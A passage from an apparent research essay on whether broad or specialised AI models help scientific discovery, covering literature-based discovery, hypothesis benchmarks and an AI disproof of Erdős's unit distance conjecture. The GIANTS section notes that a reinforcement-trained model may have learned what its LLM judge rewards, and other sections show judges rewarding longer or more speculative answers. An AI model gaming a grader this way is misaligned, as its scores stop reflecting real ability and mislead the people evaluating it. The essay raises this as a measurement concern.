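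Dunbar's results count against the popular idea that discoveries come from wild analogies, at least in one field. They are weaker evidence about which useful analogies scientists miss, because molecular biologists in a meeting can't offer an analogy from a field that none of them knows. Dunbar also found that the scientists rarely remembered their analogies afterwards, which is a reason to distrust both famous stories of inspiration and reference lists as records of where ideas came from.

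### The cost of knowing two fields

The economist Benjamin Jones offers an explanation of why scientists stay close to home. In the model of Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the cost of an inventor's education is:

cost = (b × D)^ε

The breadth of the inventor's expertise is b, and the depth of knowledge, D, is how much there is to learn before reaching the frontier. The exponent ε is positive, so learning more always takes more education. If D doubles and students get no more education, b has to halve. As knowledge grows, people therefore study for longer, specialise more and work in larger teams.

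American patents from 1975 to 1999 fit this prediction. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and the chance that a solo inventor would switch fields between two patents fell by about 6% per decade. These are rough measures. Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. Patents also cover inventions rather than all of science, and the data are now old.

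More recently, Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work has. According to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in a researcher's specialisation is associated with 25.7% more impact.

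The apparent conflict between the pivot penalty and Shi and Evans's result about expeditions may arise because the two studies measure different distances. Shi and Evans compare the authors' background with the journal they publish in, while Hill and colleagues compare researchers' new work with their own earlier work. A physicist who uses familiar physics to solve a problem for a biology journal has moved a long way by the first measure, but perhaps not by the second. If so, ideas from one field can be useful in another, but researchers who try to master a new field usually face the pivot penalty.

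Aguirre assumes that human experts can supply whatever a narrow tool lacks, but to recruit the right colleague, a scientist has to know roughly what is missing. Einstein could ask Grossmann for help because he already knew that he needed the mathematics of curvature. Teams do help produce unusual combinations, which Uzzi and colleagues found in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of papers with one. But when nobody on the team suspects that another field is relevant, someone or something has to search other fields.

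### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist, showed in 1986 that such a search doesn't require expertise in either field. He thought that libraries contained "undiscovered public knowledge": facts that were all in print, but in separate literatures that nobody had read together. His best-known example works like this:

1. Start with a problem, C. Swanson's was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten and cut off the blood.
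2. Collect the features of C that its literature describes, and call them B. Researchers had found that patients' blood tended to be thick, that their platelets clumped together easily, and that their blood vessels constricted too much.
3. Search other literatures for something, A, that changes B. Nutrition researchers had found that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and blood vessels less prone to constrict.
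4. Check that nobody has already connected A with C.
5. Propose the missing link, which here is that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

A trial soon followed. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. Patients on fish oil tolerated cold better, but only if they had the primary form, which has no underlying disease. Swanson took the early results as support for his general point that connecting separate literatures can yield new knowledge. The trial was small, but few computer-assisted hypotheses of that period got any clinical test.

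The procedure requires people to choose the disease, decide which of its features matter, and read the papers closely enough to see whether A changes B in the helpful direction, since a substance that thickens the blood would share as many words with the Raynaud literature as one that thins it. The procedure also produces far too many candidates. If a disease has 100 recorded features and 100 substances affect each, up to 10,000 substances could fit the pattern.

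*A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) describes later systems. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser built ARROWSMITH, a program that lists the B terms connecting two sets of articles. The user has to supply both sets, so the program is more useful for examining a suspected link than for thinking of one. MOLIERE, from 2017, builds a network from medical abstracts and looks for short paths between topics. KnIT extracted facts from papers and used them to suggest which enzymes modify p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer. Most recent work uses language models, which can read a sentence about fish oil and report whether it describes an increase or a decrease.

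### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues searched for thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity, without using hand-picked B terms. They used Word2vec, a program that reads text and gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. It adjusts the numbers until each word's vector predicts the words around it well. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together.

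The researchers trained the program on about 3.3 million abstracts and ranked materials by how well their vectors matched the vector for "thermoelectric". Some of the top materials had never appeared in an abstract with that word, but ranked highly because they appeared near terms such as "band gap" and "chalcogenide", which are also common in writing about thermoelectrics. These terms correspond to Swanson's B, but the program found them itself.

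Tshitoyan and colleagues tested the method by training it only on abstracts from before a chosen year, then checking which materials scientists went on to study. Over the next five years, scientists studied its top 50 materials as thermoelectrics at about eight times the rate of random materials that nobody had yet tried for this purpose. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, one of the best modern thermoelectrics, would have ranked among the top five materials four years before anyone reported it.

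This is good evidence that a small, narrow model can find neglected candidates. A version trained on Wikipedia's broader and much larger body of text did worse on questions about materials. But the measure of success was mostly whether scientists went on to study the suggested materials, and a method could do well on that by predicting research trends. The researchers also chose the target property, and the search stayed within materials science, so the program could not have suggested a different way to make electricity from heat.

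With gene databases, Swanson's method and word vectors, most of the breadth is in the collection being searched, and the tool itself can be simple. But each tool finds only the kind of similarity its designers built into it, such as matching sequences or shared vocabulary. All three would probably miss the connection between two fields that describe the same mechanism in completely different words.

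When a tool finds an idea in a distant field, a researcher still has to be interested in it. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes SciMuse, a system that proposes collaborations between pairs of researchers. Research group leaders rated proposals that included them as one of the two partners, and they were less interested when the other partner came from a distant field. The lower ratings may only reflect a preference for what is familiar.

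### Picking one paper out of fifteen

Language models can use more than shared vocabulary to match a paper to a research question, and MOOSE-Star's retrieval task directly tests how well they do this. Models have to pick the right paper from a pool of 15. Yang and Bing gave them the research question, a survey of earlier methods, and each paper's title and abstract. About a third of the wrong papers resembled the question or the right answer, and the rest were chosen at random. All the questions came from papers published in October 2025.

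| Model | Right choices |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 6.70% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B, before training | 28.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.02% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.50% |
| The 7-billion-parameter model, after training | 54.37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.89% |

A small model, fine-tuned on about 152,000 examples of this task, thus matched or beat some of the strongest general models of early 2026. Yang and Bing also tested it on the second task, hypothesis composition, where training helped but it still trailed the large models by a wide margin. They infer that retrieval may depend more on "activating and organizing latent scientific associations already present in the base model". On this view, the small model had learned the connections in its original broad training but couldn't use them reliably until it was fine-tuned.

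Yang and Bing did not test that explanation directly. A good test would be to train a second model of the same size only on biomedical text, give it the same practice, and compare the two. Another of their results fits the explanation less well. Accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of examples to about 100,000. If practice only helped the model use knowledge it already had, accuracy might have leveled off sooner. Yang and Bing suggest that the model was acquiring a general intuition for which ideas belong together.

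The comparison with the large models also favours the small model, because it had been trained on thousands of questions with the same format and scoring rule and they hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 45.02% also probably understates what it can do. When Yang and Bing replaced the random papers with more papers that resembled the right answer, which should have made the task harder, Sonnet's score rose to 58.69%, while the other models' scores barely changed. Sonnet beat the small model by about five points on that version, and scored 91.44% to the small model's 78.58% when all 14 wrong papers were random.

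For the dispute over breadth, the more serious problem is that the test does not measure how far each inspiration's field is from the question's. The questions come mainly from biomedicine and neighbouring sciences, and many of the inspirations are probably from the same field as the question. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether the small model is as good with ideas from a distant field, such as physics, as with ideas from the question's own field. The test does show that a small general model, trained further for one job, can do that job about as well as much larger models, but it provides no evidence about a model trained on only one field.

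### Patel's question

One might expect language models that have absorbed so many literatures to find links like Swanson's often. In a 2023 interview with Amodei, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure.

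The writer Gwern Branwen proposed an answer in *LLM Daydreaming*. Branwen points to two differences between language models and people. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can't build on its own new ideas. It also thinks only when someone gives it a task. People's minds wander, and an insight may arrive when they are working on something else or on nothing at all. Branwen suggests imitating this with a loop:

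1. A program picks two pieces of knowledge at random.
2. A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program stores the best results, which can then become ingredients in later rounds.

The drawback is cost, because almost every pair is useless. Branwen's rough upper limit is 20 times as much background search as ordinary work, and few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight.

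A thorough search of the scientific literature would take far more compute. Ten million papers make about 5 × 10^13 pairs. If a model with 7 billion parameters processed 2,000 tokens for each pair, at two operations per parameter per token, the total would be 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 70 times Aguirre's figure for training GPT-4, and it covers only pairs, with a small model and no critic. The critic would also have to be extremely accurate. If one pair in a million is valuable and the critic wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others, about a thousand bad ideas will get through for every good one.

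Branwen worries that the search can't be limited to relevant facts, because the most remote connections may be the important ones. If so, narrow models would miss nearly everything. In a literature of 100 equal-sized fields, 99% of all pairs would cross a boundary between fields, and 100 narrow models, one for each field, could examine only the remaining 1%. But they would miss 99% of the useful pairs only if distant pairs were, on average, as promising as close ones. The biologists Dunbar studied got almost all their useful analogies from within biology, and the most cited papers in Uzzi and colleagues' data mostly used familiar combinations. Swanson's requirement of a shared B discards most of the hopeless pairs with little computation, before any model has to examine them.

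Taken literally, Patel's complaint is now out of date. AI systems made new discoveries in mathematics in 2026, including an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem was already well known, so the model did not need to search for a question. This suggests that models can make discoveries without background search, though such search might still help with questions that nobody has thought to ask.

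Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer, or an expert with enough time, can check a proof without doing an experiment. Patel's own example was a cure, and a medical connection has to be tested on patients. Testing Swanson's connection required only capsules and volunteers, but the first results, from 32 people, still took about two years to arrive.

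## Combining ideas into a hypothesis

Someone who finds a useful paper still has to turn it into a hypothesis. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well small models can do this. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed far behind the strongest general models even after special training. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter model beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro by about a third. If small models can match large ones at this step, a strict compute cap would do little harm to it.

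### Writing a hypothesis from the right paper

Yang and Bing tested composition as well as retrieval. For composition, they gave each model the right inspiration along with the research question and survey. When a hypothesis needed several inspirations, the model wrote one part for each and was given the correct earlier parts. Each part had to explain what existing research was missing, what mechanism might fill the gap, and how to study it.

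GPT-4o then compared the answer with the published hypothesis and awarded up to four points for each of the three elements, depending on how much of the published content the answer covered. The maximum score was 12.

To train the small model, Yang and Bing had a 32-billion-parameter model write many hypotheses, threw out the ones that matched the published versions poorly, and fine-tuned the small model to imitate about 97,000 of the rest. All the training papers were older than the test papers.

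| Model | Score out of 12 | Answer length (trained small model = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7-billion-parameter model, before training | 4.05 | 1.1 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, after training | 5.02 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.18 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.42 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.70 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.28 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.82 | 2.4 |

The trained model in the table learned both retrieval and composition. A version trained only on composition scored 4.74 at best, so learning to choose papers seems to help a little with using them.

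The scoring rule doesn't penalize extra material, so a model can raise its score by listing every mechanism and experiment that might be relevant. The two top scorers wrote by far the longest answers. But length doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than the trained small model with shorter answers, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.4 points higher with answers only about a quarter longer.

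The small model usually found something in the right direction but almost never reproduced a paper's idea in detail. In a further test on 200 papers, the search ranked the right inspiration in its top 50 for 56 of them. Given that inspiration, the small model scored at least 4 points on 45 of the 56 papers, and GPT-5.4 did so on 51. The small model scored at least 8 points on 1 paper, and GPT-5.4 did so on 32.

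### One hypothesis from question to score

The spinal injury question, about helping microglia survive by protecting their lysosomes, shows what these points measure. The survey that came with it said that losing microglia makes the damage worse, and that a gene called TREM2 affects these cells in other diseases but nobody had studied it in spinal injury. GPT-5.4 did the composing, in two rounds:

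1. The search supplied a review of lysosome damage. GPT-5.4 proposed that injury makes the membranes of lysosomes leak, that the escaping enzymes kill the microglia, and that stabilising the membranes would save them. The published hypothesis has the same mechanism, but it also gives a protein called galectin-3 a part in triggering cell death, and it describes particular experiments. GPT-5.4 scored 9 out of 12.
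2. The search supplied a study of TFEB, a protein that switches on the genes for making lysosomes. GPT-5.4 proposed that TFEB fails to switch on properly after the injury, and that activating it would let microglia rebuild their lysosomes. The published hypothesis also relies on activating TFEB. This time GPT-5.4 scored 12 out of 12.

The perfect score is too high. GPT-5.4 left out the cell line, the chemical and one of the signalling proteins in the published method. It also suggested that TREM2 may help microglia by letting TFEB work, so that mice without TREM2 would be worse off. The scientists concluded instead that removing TREM2 helped activate TFEB and rescued the cells.

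GPT-5.4 offered this suggestion only as an extra idea to test, and the grading did not penalize extra ideas. A laboratory that followed it would have started with the wrong expectation about the paper's main gene. GPT-5.4's proposed comparison of mice with and without TREM2 would probably have exposed the mistake.

### Predicting the next paper

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models less information and no research question. Each model read summaries of two "parent" papers and had to predict the insight of a later paper that built on both.

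The data came from 17,839 preprints. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked two earlier papers whose ideas the preprint combined, and explained what the combination made possible. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote this explanation as a standalone statement, which served as the correct answer.

He-Yueya and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B on 10,335 of these examples, all from language technology and published before July 2023. The 7,504 test papers were newer and covered 16 fields, including physics, economics and biology. But Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so its original training may have included many of the test papers. The Gemini models' training may have included many of them too.

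The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's own attempts instead of showing it right answers. The model wrote eight insights for each pair of parents. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each insight from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one, and the program adjusted the model to make higher-rated insights more likely. In the final test, Gemini 3 Pro rated the answers using the same instructions.

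| Model | Average score out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate the right answers | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate the right answers and reasoning that leads to them | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 5.97 |

The last model beat Gemini 3 Pro by 35%, and by 34% on the test papers that shared no parent with the training set. Even so, a score of 5 or 6 means an answer overlaps with the real insight but misses at least one core mechanism or gets an assumption wrong.

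The model was trained only on language technology, but it improved in every field. It gained 1.0 points in language technology, 1.3 in physics and 1.5 in quantitative biology. If the training had mainly taught it facts about language technology, it should have gained most there. It probably learned something that applies across fields, perhaps how to combine papers or what kind of answer the judge rewards.

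A small check with people suggests that training led to at least some real improvement. Two doctoral students in computer science rated 30 pairs of insights, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, for similarity to the real insight. Leaving out ties, they rated the trained model's insight as closer in 89.7% of pairs. They did not rate any of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, so we don't know from this check whether people would agree that the small model beat it.

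### Why the two experiments disagree

The training methods explain much of the difference. Yang and Bing used imitation, which raised their small model's score by about one point out of 12. Imitation also helped only modestly in the experiment by He-Yueya and colleagues, adding about 0.3 points. The large gain came when they rewarded the model for nearly the same thing that the test measured.

Training and testing used different Gemini models as judges, to make it harder for the small model to succeed by exploiting one judge's quirks. But both judges followed the same rules, some of which were not obvious from the task. The models had to produce an insight or a research direction that connected the two parents, but the judges were instructed to mark an answer down if it generalised the insight or proposed a new direction.

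The small model had many chances to learn this. It trained for 400 steps, with 64 pairs of papers per step and eight answers per pair, so it received about 200,000 ratings, while Gemini 3 Pro received none. A fairer comparison would show Gemini the judge's rules or train a larger model with the same reward.

The tasks also favour different strengths. Yang and Bing give the model a research question, which narrows the range of sensible answers, and their scoring rewards filling in mechanisms and experiments. Two parent papers without a question could lead to many good ideas, and a model that knows more science may be no better at guessing which one somebody published. Length may also matter less in He-Yueya and colleagues' task, because the judge rates overall similarity instead of counting the points covered, but they don't compare answer lengths.

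Both experiments make combining ideas easier than it is in real research, because someone who had seen the finished paper chose the sources. In practice, a model would also encounter sources that lead nowhere and have to recognise them.

The untrained Qwen3-4B did about as well as two much larger Gemini models. He-Yueya and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not making models better at this task. Another possible explanation is that their test misses what larger models do better. Gemini 3 Pro comfortably beat the trained 7-billion-parameter model when Yang and Bing asked for a full hypothesis, and it seems unlikely that this advantage would disappear just because the question was missing.

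Yang and Bing's scores for two pairs of related models also suggest a modest benefit from size. GPT-4o scored 5.99 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 5.18, but GPT-4o's answers were 50% longer, and GPT-4o was also the judge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.70 and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash 6.42, even though Flash wrote more. Yang and Bing think that composition depends more than retrieval does on a model's underlying scientific reasoning. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval, composition and the ranking of hypotheses on papers from 12 disciplines. It reports that the models' strength is in retrieval.

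Size therefore seems to help with composition, though it probably explains only part of the gap between 5.02 and 7.82, because GPT-5.4 also gained from writing more. These results provide little evidence about the effect of breadth, because all the small models began with broad training.

### General and biomedical models on the same evidence

*HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026) comes closer to comparing broad models with specialised ones. The researchers combined three databases of human biochemistry into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link records a relationship, such as an enzyme's role in a reaction. They took 550 paths from this graph, each leading from an enzyme, through several intermediate steps, to a rare disease. For 94.5% of the paths, they found no PubMed paper that mentioned both the enzyme and the disease, so the models could rarely have memorised the connection.

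Four general and two biomedical models wrote hypotheses about each path. LLM judges scored these on relevance, mechanism, testability, novelty and how well the evidence supported the claim, with up to five points for each. The figures below average the results from two prompts that showed the model the full path:

| Model | Type | Total out of 25 | Support from evidence, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
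| Qwen3-235B | General | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 16.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | General | 16.7 | 2.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | Biomedical | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| BioMistral-7B | Biomedical | 10.0 | 2.1 |

MedGemma beat a general model with more than twice as many parameters, and it ranked second on support from evidence, behind a model almost nine times its size. Okonkwo and colleagues suggest that biomedical training helped it use the paths. But BioMistral, which also had biomedical training, finished last, so specialisation alone was not enough. The six models differ in size, age and developer as well as in training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Both specialists began as general models, so the experiment also didn't test a purely biomedical model.

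Okonkwo and colleagues then checked whether the models were using the paths by shuffling the intermediate steps while keeping the enzyme and the disease in place. With one of the prompts, the average score for support from evidence fell from 2.81 to 2.01, and the scores of Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet and MedGemma each fell by nearly a point or more. With the other prompt, BioMistral's score hardly changed, which suggests that it wasn't using the order of the steps.

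The experiment also showed a weakness in LLM judges, whose total scores favoured speculative hypotheses over ones based on the evidence. Models that were given only the names of the enzyme and the disease got the highest totals, averaging 16.7, compared with about 15 for models that were given the full path. The judges gave the names-only hypotheses lower marks for evidence but higher marks for relevance, testability and novelty. Three human experts, who did not know what each model had been given, agreed that the names-only hypotheses contained speculative leaps on 50 of the 55 paths they reviewed.

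### Whether broad knowledge brings varied ideas

A model that has read about every field could in principle suggest many different ways to approach a problem. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested how varied general models' suggestions are. They gave 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology* to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read a paper's full text and proposed a new hypothesis to extend it, ten separate times.

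A program turned each hypothesis into a vector and calculated how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between two hypotheses from the same model and only slightly lower, 0.64, between two from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39, so the measure did distinguish unrelated ideas.

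Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained, using the Vendi score:

V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the ten hypotheses, divided by ten. They describe how strongly the hypotheses cluster. The score ranges from 1, when all ten hypotheses are identical, to 10, when they have nothing in common.

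| Set of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All from one model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| From ten different models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| About ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. All 12 models are general, so broad knowledge doesn't guarantee varied ideas. It could still help, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included no narrow models. Judging whether 3.6 is low would also require giving scientists the same task, since any paper has a limited number of sensible next steps.

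Bisht and colleagues suspect that the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters like. Raters tend to like familiar ideas, and earlier research has found that such training makes a model's output less varied. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that the models were trained on much the same literature. Comparing the same models before and after preference training could help tell the two apart.

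Okonkwo and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models only the name of an enzyme and asked for a link to a disease. The models mostly wrote about common conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. They seldom brought up rare diseases unprompted, but they could write a plausible hypothesis about one when a database search supplied its name. A team that wants varied ideas might therefore gain more by varying the papers and facts it gives a model than by consulting more models.

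### Good ideas that score badly

Most of the evidence on composition comes from hindsight benchmarks, which treat one published idea as the right answer. If such a benchmark were built on Swanson's work, a model might propose that another food that makes platelets less sticky could help people with Raynaud's disease. That idea would lose marks for differing from Swanson's, even if it worked better than fish oil.

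He-Yueya and colleagues' data have a version of this problem. When several later papers built on the same two parents, the researchers kept only the insight from the most cited one. A model could perfectly predict the insight of another of those papers and still get a low score, even though scientists had thought that insight worth publishing. The judge's rules make this more likely, because a "reasonable extension" of the right answer does not count as the same idea. The right answer also may not be the later paper's main contribution, since Gemini 2.5 Flash could select any technique or design choice that drew on both parents.

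Yang and Bing's results show that the score depends on using the same inspiration as the original scientists. Their trained model scored 5.02 with that inspiration, 3.37 when they replaced it with a closely related paper, and 2.78 with less similar substitutes. Some of the hypotheses from substitutes were probably worse, but others may just have been different, and we can't tell which from the score.

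The problem gets worse when developers use the score as a reward. A model that learns to match published papers learns to propose what scientists were about to propose anyway. That could save them time, but this training would discourage the model from proposing connections that people have missed, which are what Amodei and Patel hope for.

Hindsight benchmarks are still useful. Most random combinations of papers are worthless, while a published idea has at least persuaded its authors and usually some reviewers, so a model that often reconstructs such ideas is doing something difficult. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can combine ideas well than a low score is that it can't. Asking scientists to rate new hypotheses avoids relying on a single right answer, but their ratings have other problems.

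## Proofs that connect distant branches of mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid the main weakness of hindsight benchmarks because they have no published answer for a model to match. Any correct proof gets full credit, however much it differs from what experts expected. There is also no need to wait for an experiment, as Swanson did with fish oil.

A computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker doesn't verify that someone translated the original problem into Lean correctly, or that the result is new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas 2025 that a language model had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.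 Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977.

### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A unit square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

Erdős improved on this by using longer distances within the grid. When the points have whole-number coordinates, a step of a across and b up has squared length a² + b², and some numbers are the sum of two squares in more than one way. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Counting both orders and all the plus and minus signs gives 16 different steps of length √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 gives every point away from the edge 16 neighbours exactly one unit away, and the number of pairs rises to about 8n.

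Bigger grids have room for numbers with more such sums, so the average number of neighbours keeps growing, but very slowly. The total number of pairs is about

n^(1 + c / log log n)

where c is a constant. As n increases, log log n eventually passes any limit, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, which means that the exponent always has to sink towards 1. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that it can't stay above 4/3, and there the matter rested for four decades.

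On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

### Larger number systems

The model's idea is easier to follow if we first look at the grid as a number system. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Plotted in the plane, they form the square grid. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and likewise 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives a step of length √65:

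- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each prime that splits like this doubles the number of choices, but it also makes the step longer, so the grid has to be larger. Using the prime 5 requires about five times as many points, and using a prime near a million requires about a million times as many. Since the small primes soon run out, each further doubling multiplies the number of points by a larger factor, which is why Erdős's extra term shrinks.

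The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields, made by adding solutions of equations to the ordinary fractions. A field's size is called its degree. The field behind the Gaussian integers has degree 2, but in a field of high degree a single ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors. One can therefore keep the same prime and raise the degree, and each doubling of the neighbours will still multiply the number of points by the same factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this factor is 1,000 and that each extra pair of factors gives one doubling. With f pairs there are 2^f neighbours and n = 1,000^f points, so the number of neighbours is about n^0.1 however large f becomes, whereas Erdős had thought any such fixed power of n impossible.

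Each number in one of these fields corresponds to a point in a high-dimensional space. The construction takes all the points in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane so that no two land on the same spot.

The class number and the discriminant of a number field can each cancel the gain if they grow too fast with the field's degree. In most number fields, some choices of factors don't multiply out to an actual number, and the class number measures how often this happens. The discriminant measures how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread. Since the discriminant also limits the class number, the model's proof required an infinite sequence of fields with rising degree, a small discriminant for that degree, and a prime that keeps splitting.

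### A tower that never ends

Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build such a sequence. A class field tower starts with one field and adds successively larger ones. Only a fixed, finite set of primes may ramify, meaning they have repeated factors in the larger field. Ramification increases the discriminant, so this restriction limits the discriminant's growth at every level.

The difficulty is to show that the tower doesn't stop. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a test. The symmetries of the tower form a group, which one can describe by its generators and relations. Generators are basic symmetries that combine to make all the others, and relations are rules that make certain combinations cancel out. With too few rules, the combinations never run out. If d is the smallest possible number of generators and r the number of relations they need, the group is infinite,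 and the tower endless, whenever

r ≤ d² / 4

Forcing a chosen prime to split at every level adds one more relation. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which only 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may ramify in the tower and 101 always splits. Here d is 5 and r is at most 6. The tower narrowly passes the test, since 5² / 4 is 6.25.

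This example comes from nine mathematicians' simplified version of the proof, and gives a δ of only about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014114. With that exponent, doubling the number of points increases the average number of neighbours by about 1%. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version of the original proof that assumes only two earlier results, both about towers like these.

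### Why nobody had found it

Each of the nine mathematicians also commented on the discovery. Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem at some time. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, lists four things that had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the question, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory to see that the right fields exist. Only the last mainly requires knowledge of a distant subject.

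Will Sawin points out that the natural generalisation, which takes more and more points from one larger number field, only gives Erdős's old bound again, whichever field one picks. That result gives no reason to expect a sequence of fields to do better.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, using a family whose degree stayed bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. So at least one expert had considered the right subject without finding the answer. The model's advantage over him may have been persistence more than breadth. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and reports that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the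 crucial idea.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Aguirre's reliance on human experts has the same problem. Daniel Litt concludes that specialisation may have kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

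The two fields, both branches of pure mathematics, were also less remote from each other than the headlines implied. Coding theorists had long used infinite class field towers to make error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, and Alon had already remarked that problems like this one have close ties to number theory. This particular link was still new, and it surprised specialists.

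### Systems built for proving

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. It says nobody had trained the model specifically for mathematics, built software around it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. Other developers have built systems just for proving theorems.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, works in Lean. A language model proposes steps, a search program explores the promising ones, and Lean's check of the proof determines the reward in training. These parts are specialised, but DeepMind also fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini, a general model, to translate about a million training problems from ordinary language into Lean. People translated the olympiad problems by hand.

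In May 2026 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus, a newer agent, had resolved nine open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. According to Quanta Magazine, the team tried only the 353 problems that had already been written in formal logic. The choice of problems therefore reflects the specialised side of the system. The number of problems solved does not measure how much the agent relied on a general language model.

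In January 2026 the amateurs Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, to solve another Erdős problem, then used Aristotle, a specialised tool from the start-up Harmonic, to certify the proof. By August OpenAI's general model was writing its own Lean proofs, so checking them may soon not require a specialised model either.

Three attempts at long lists of open problems give a rough idea of success rates:

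| System | Date | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, a general model | January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, which works on formal statements | May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
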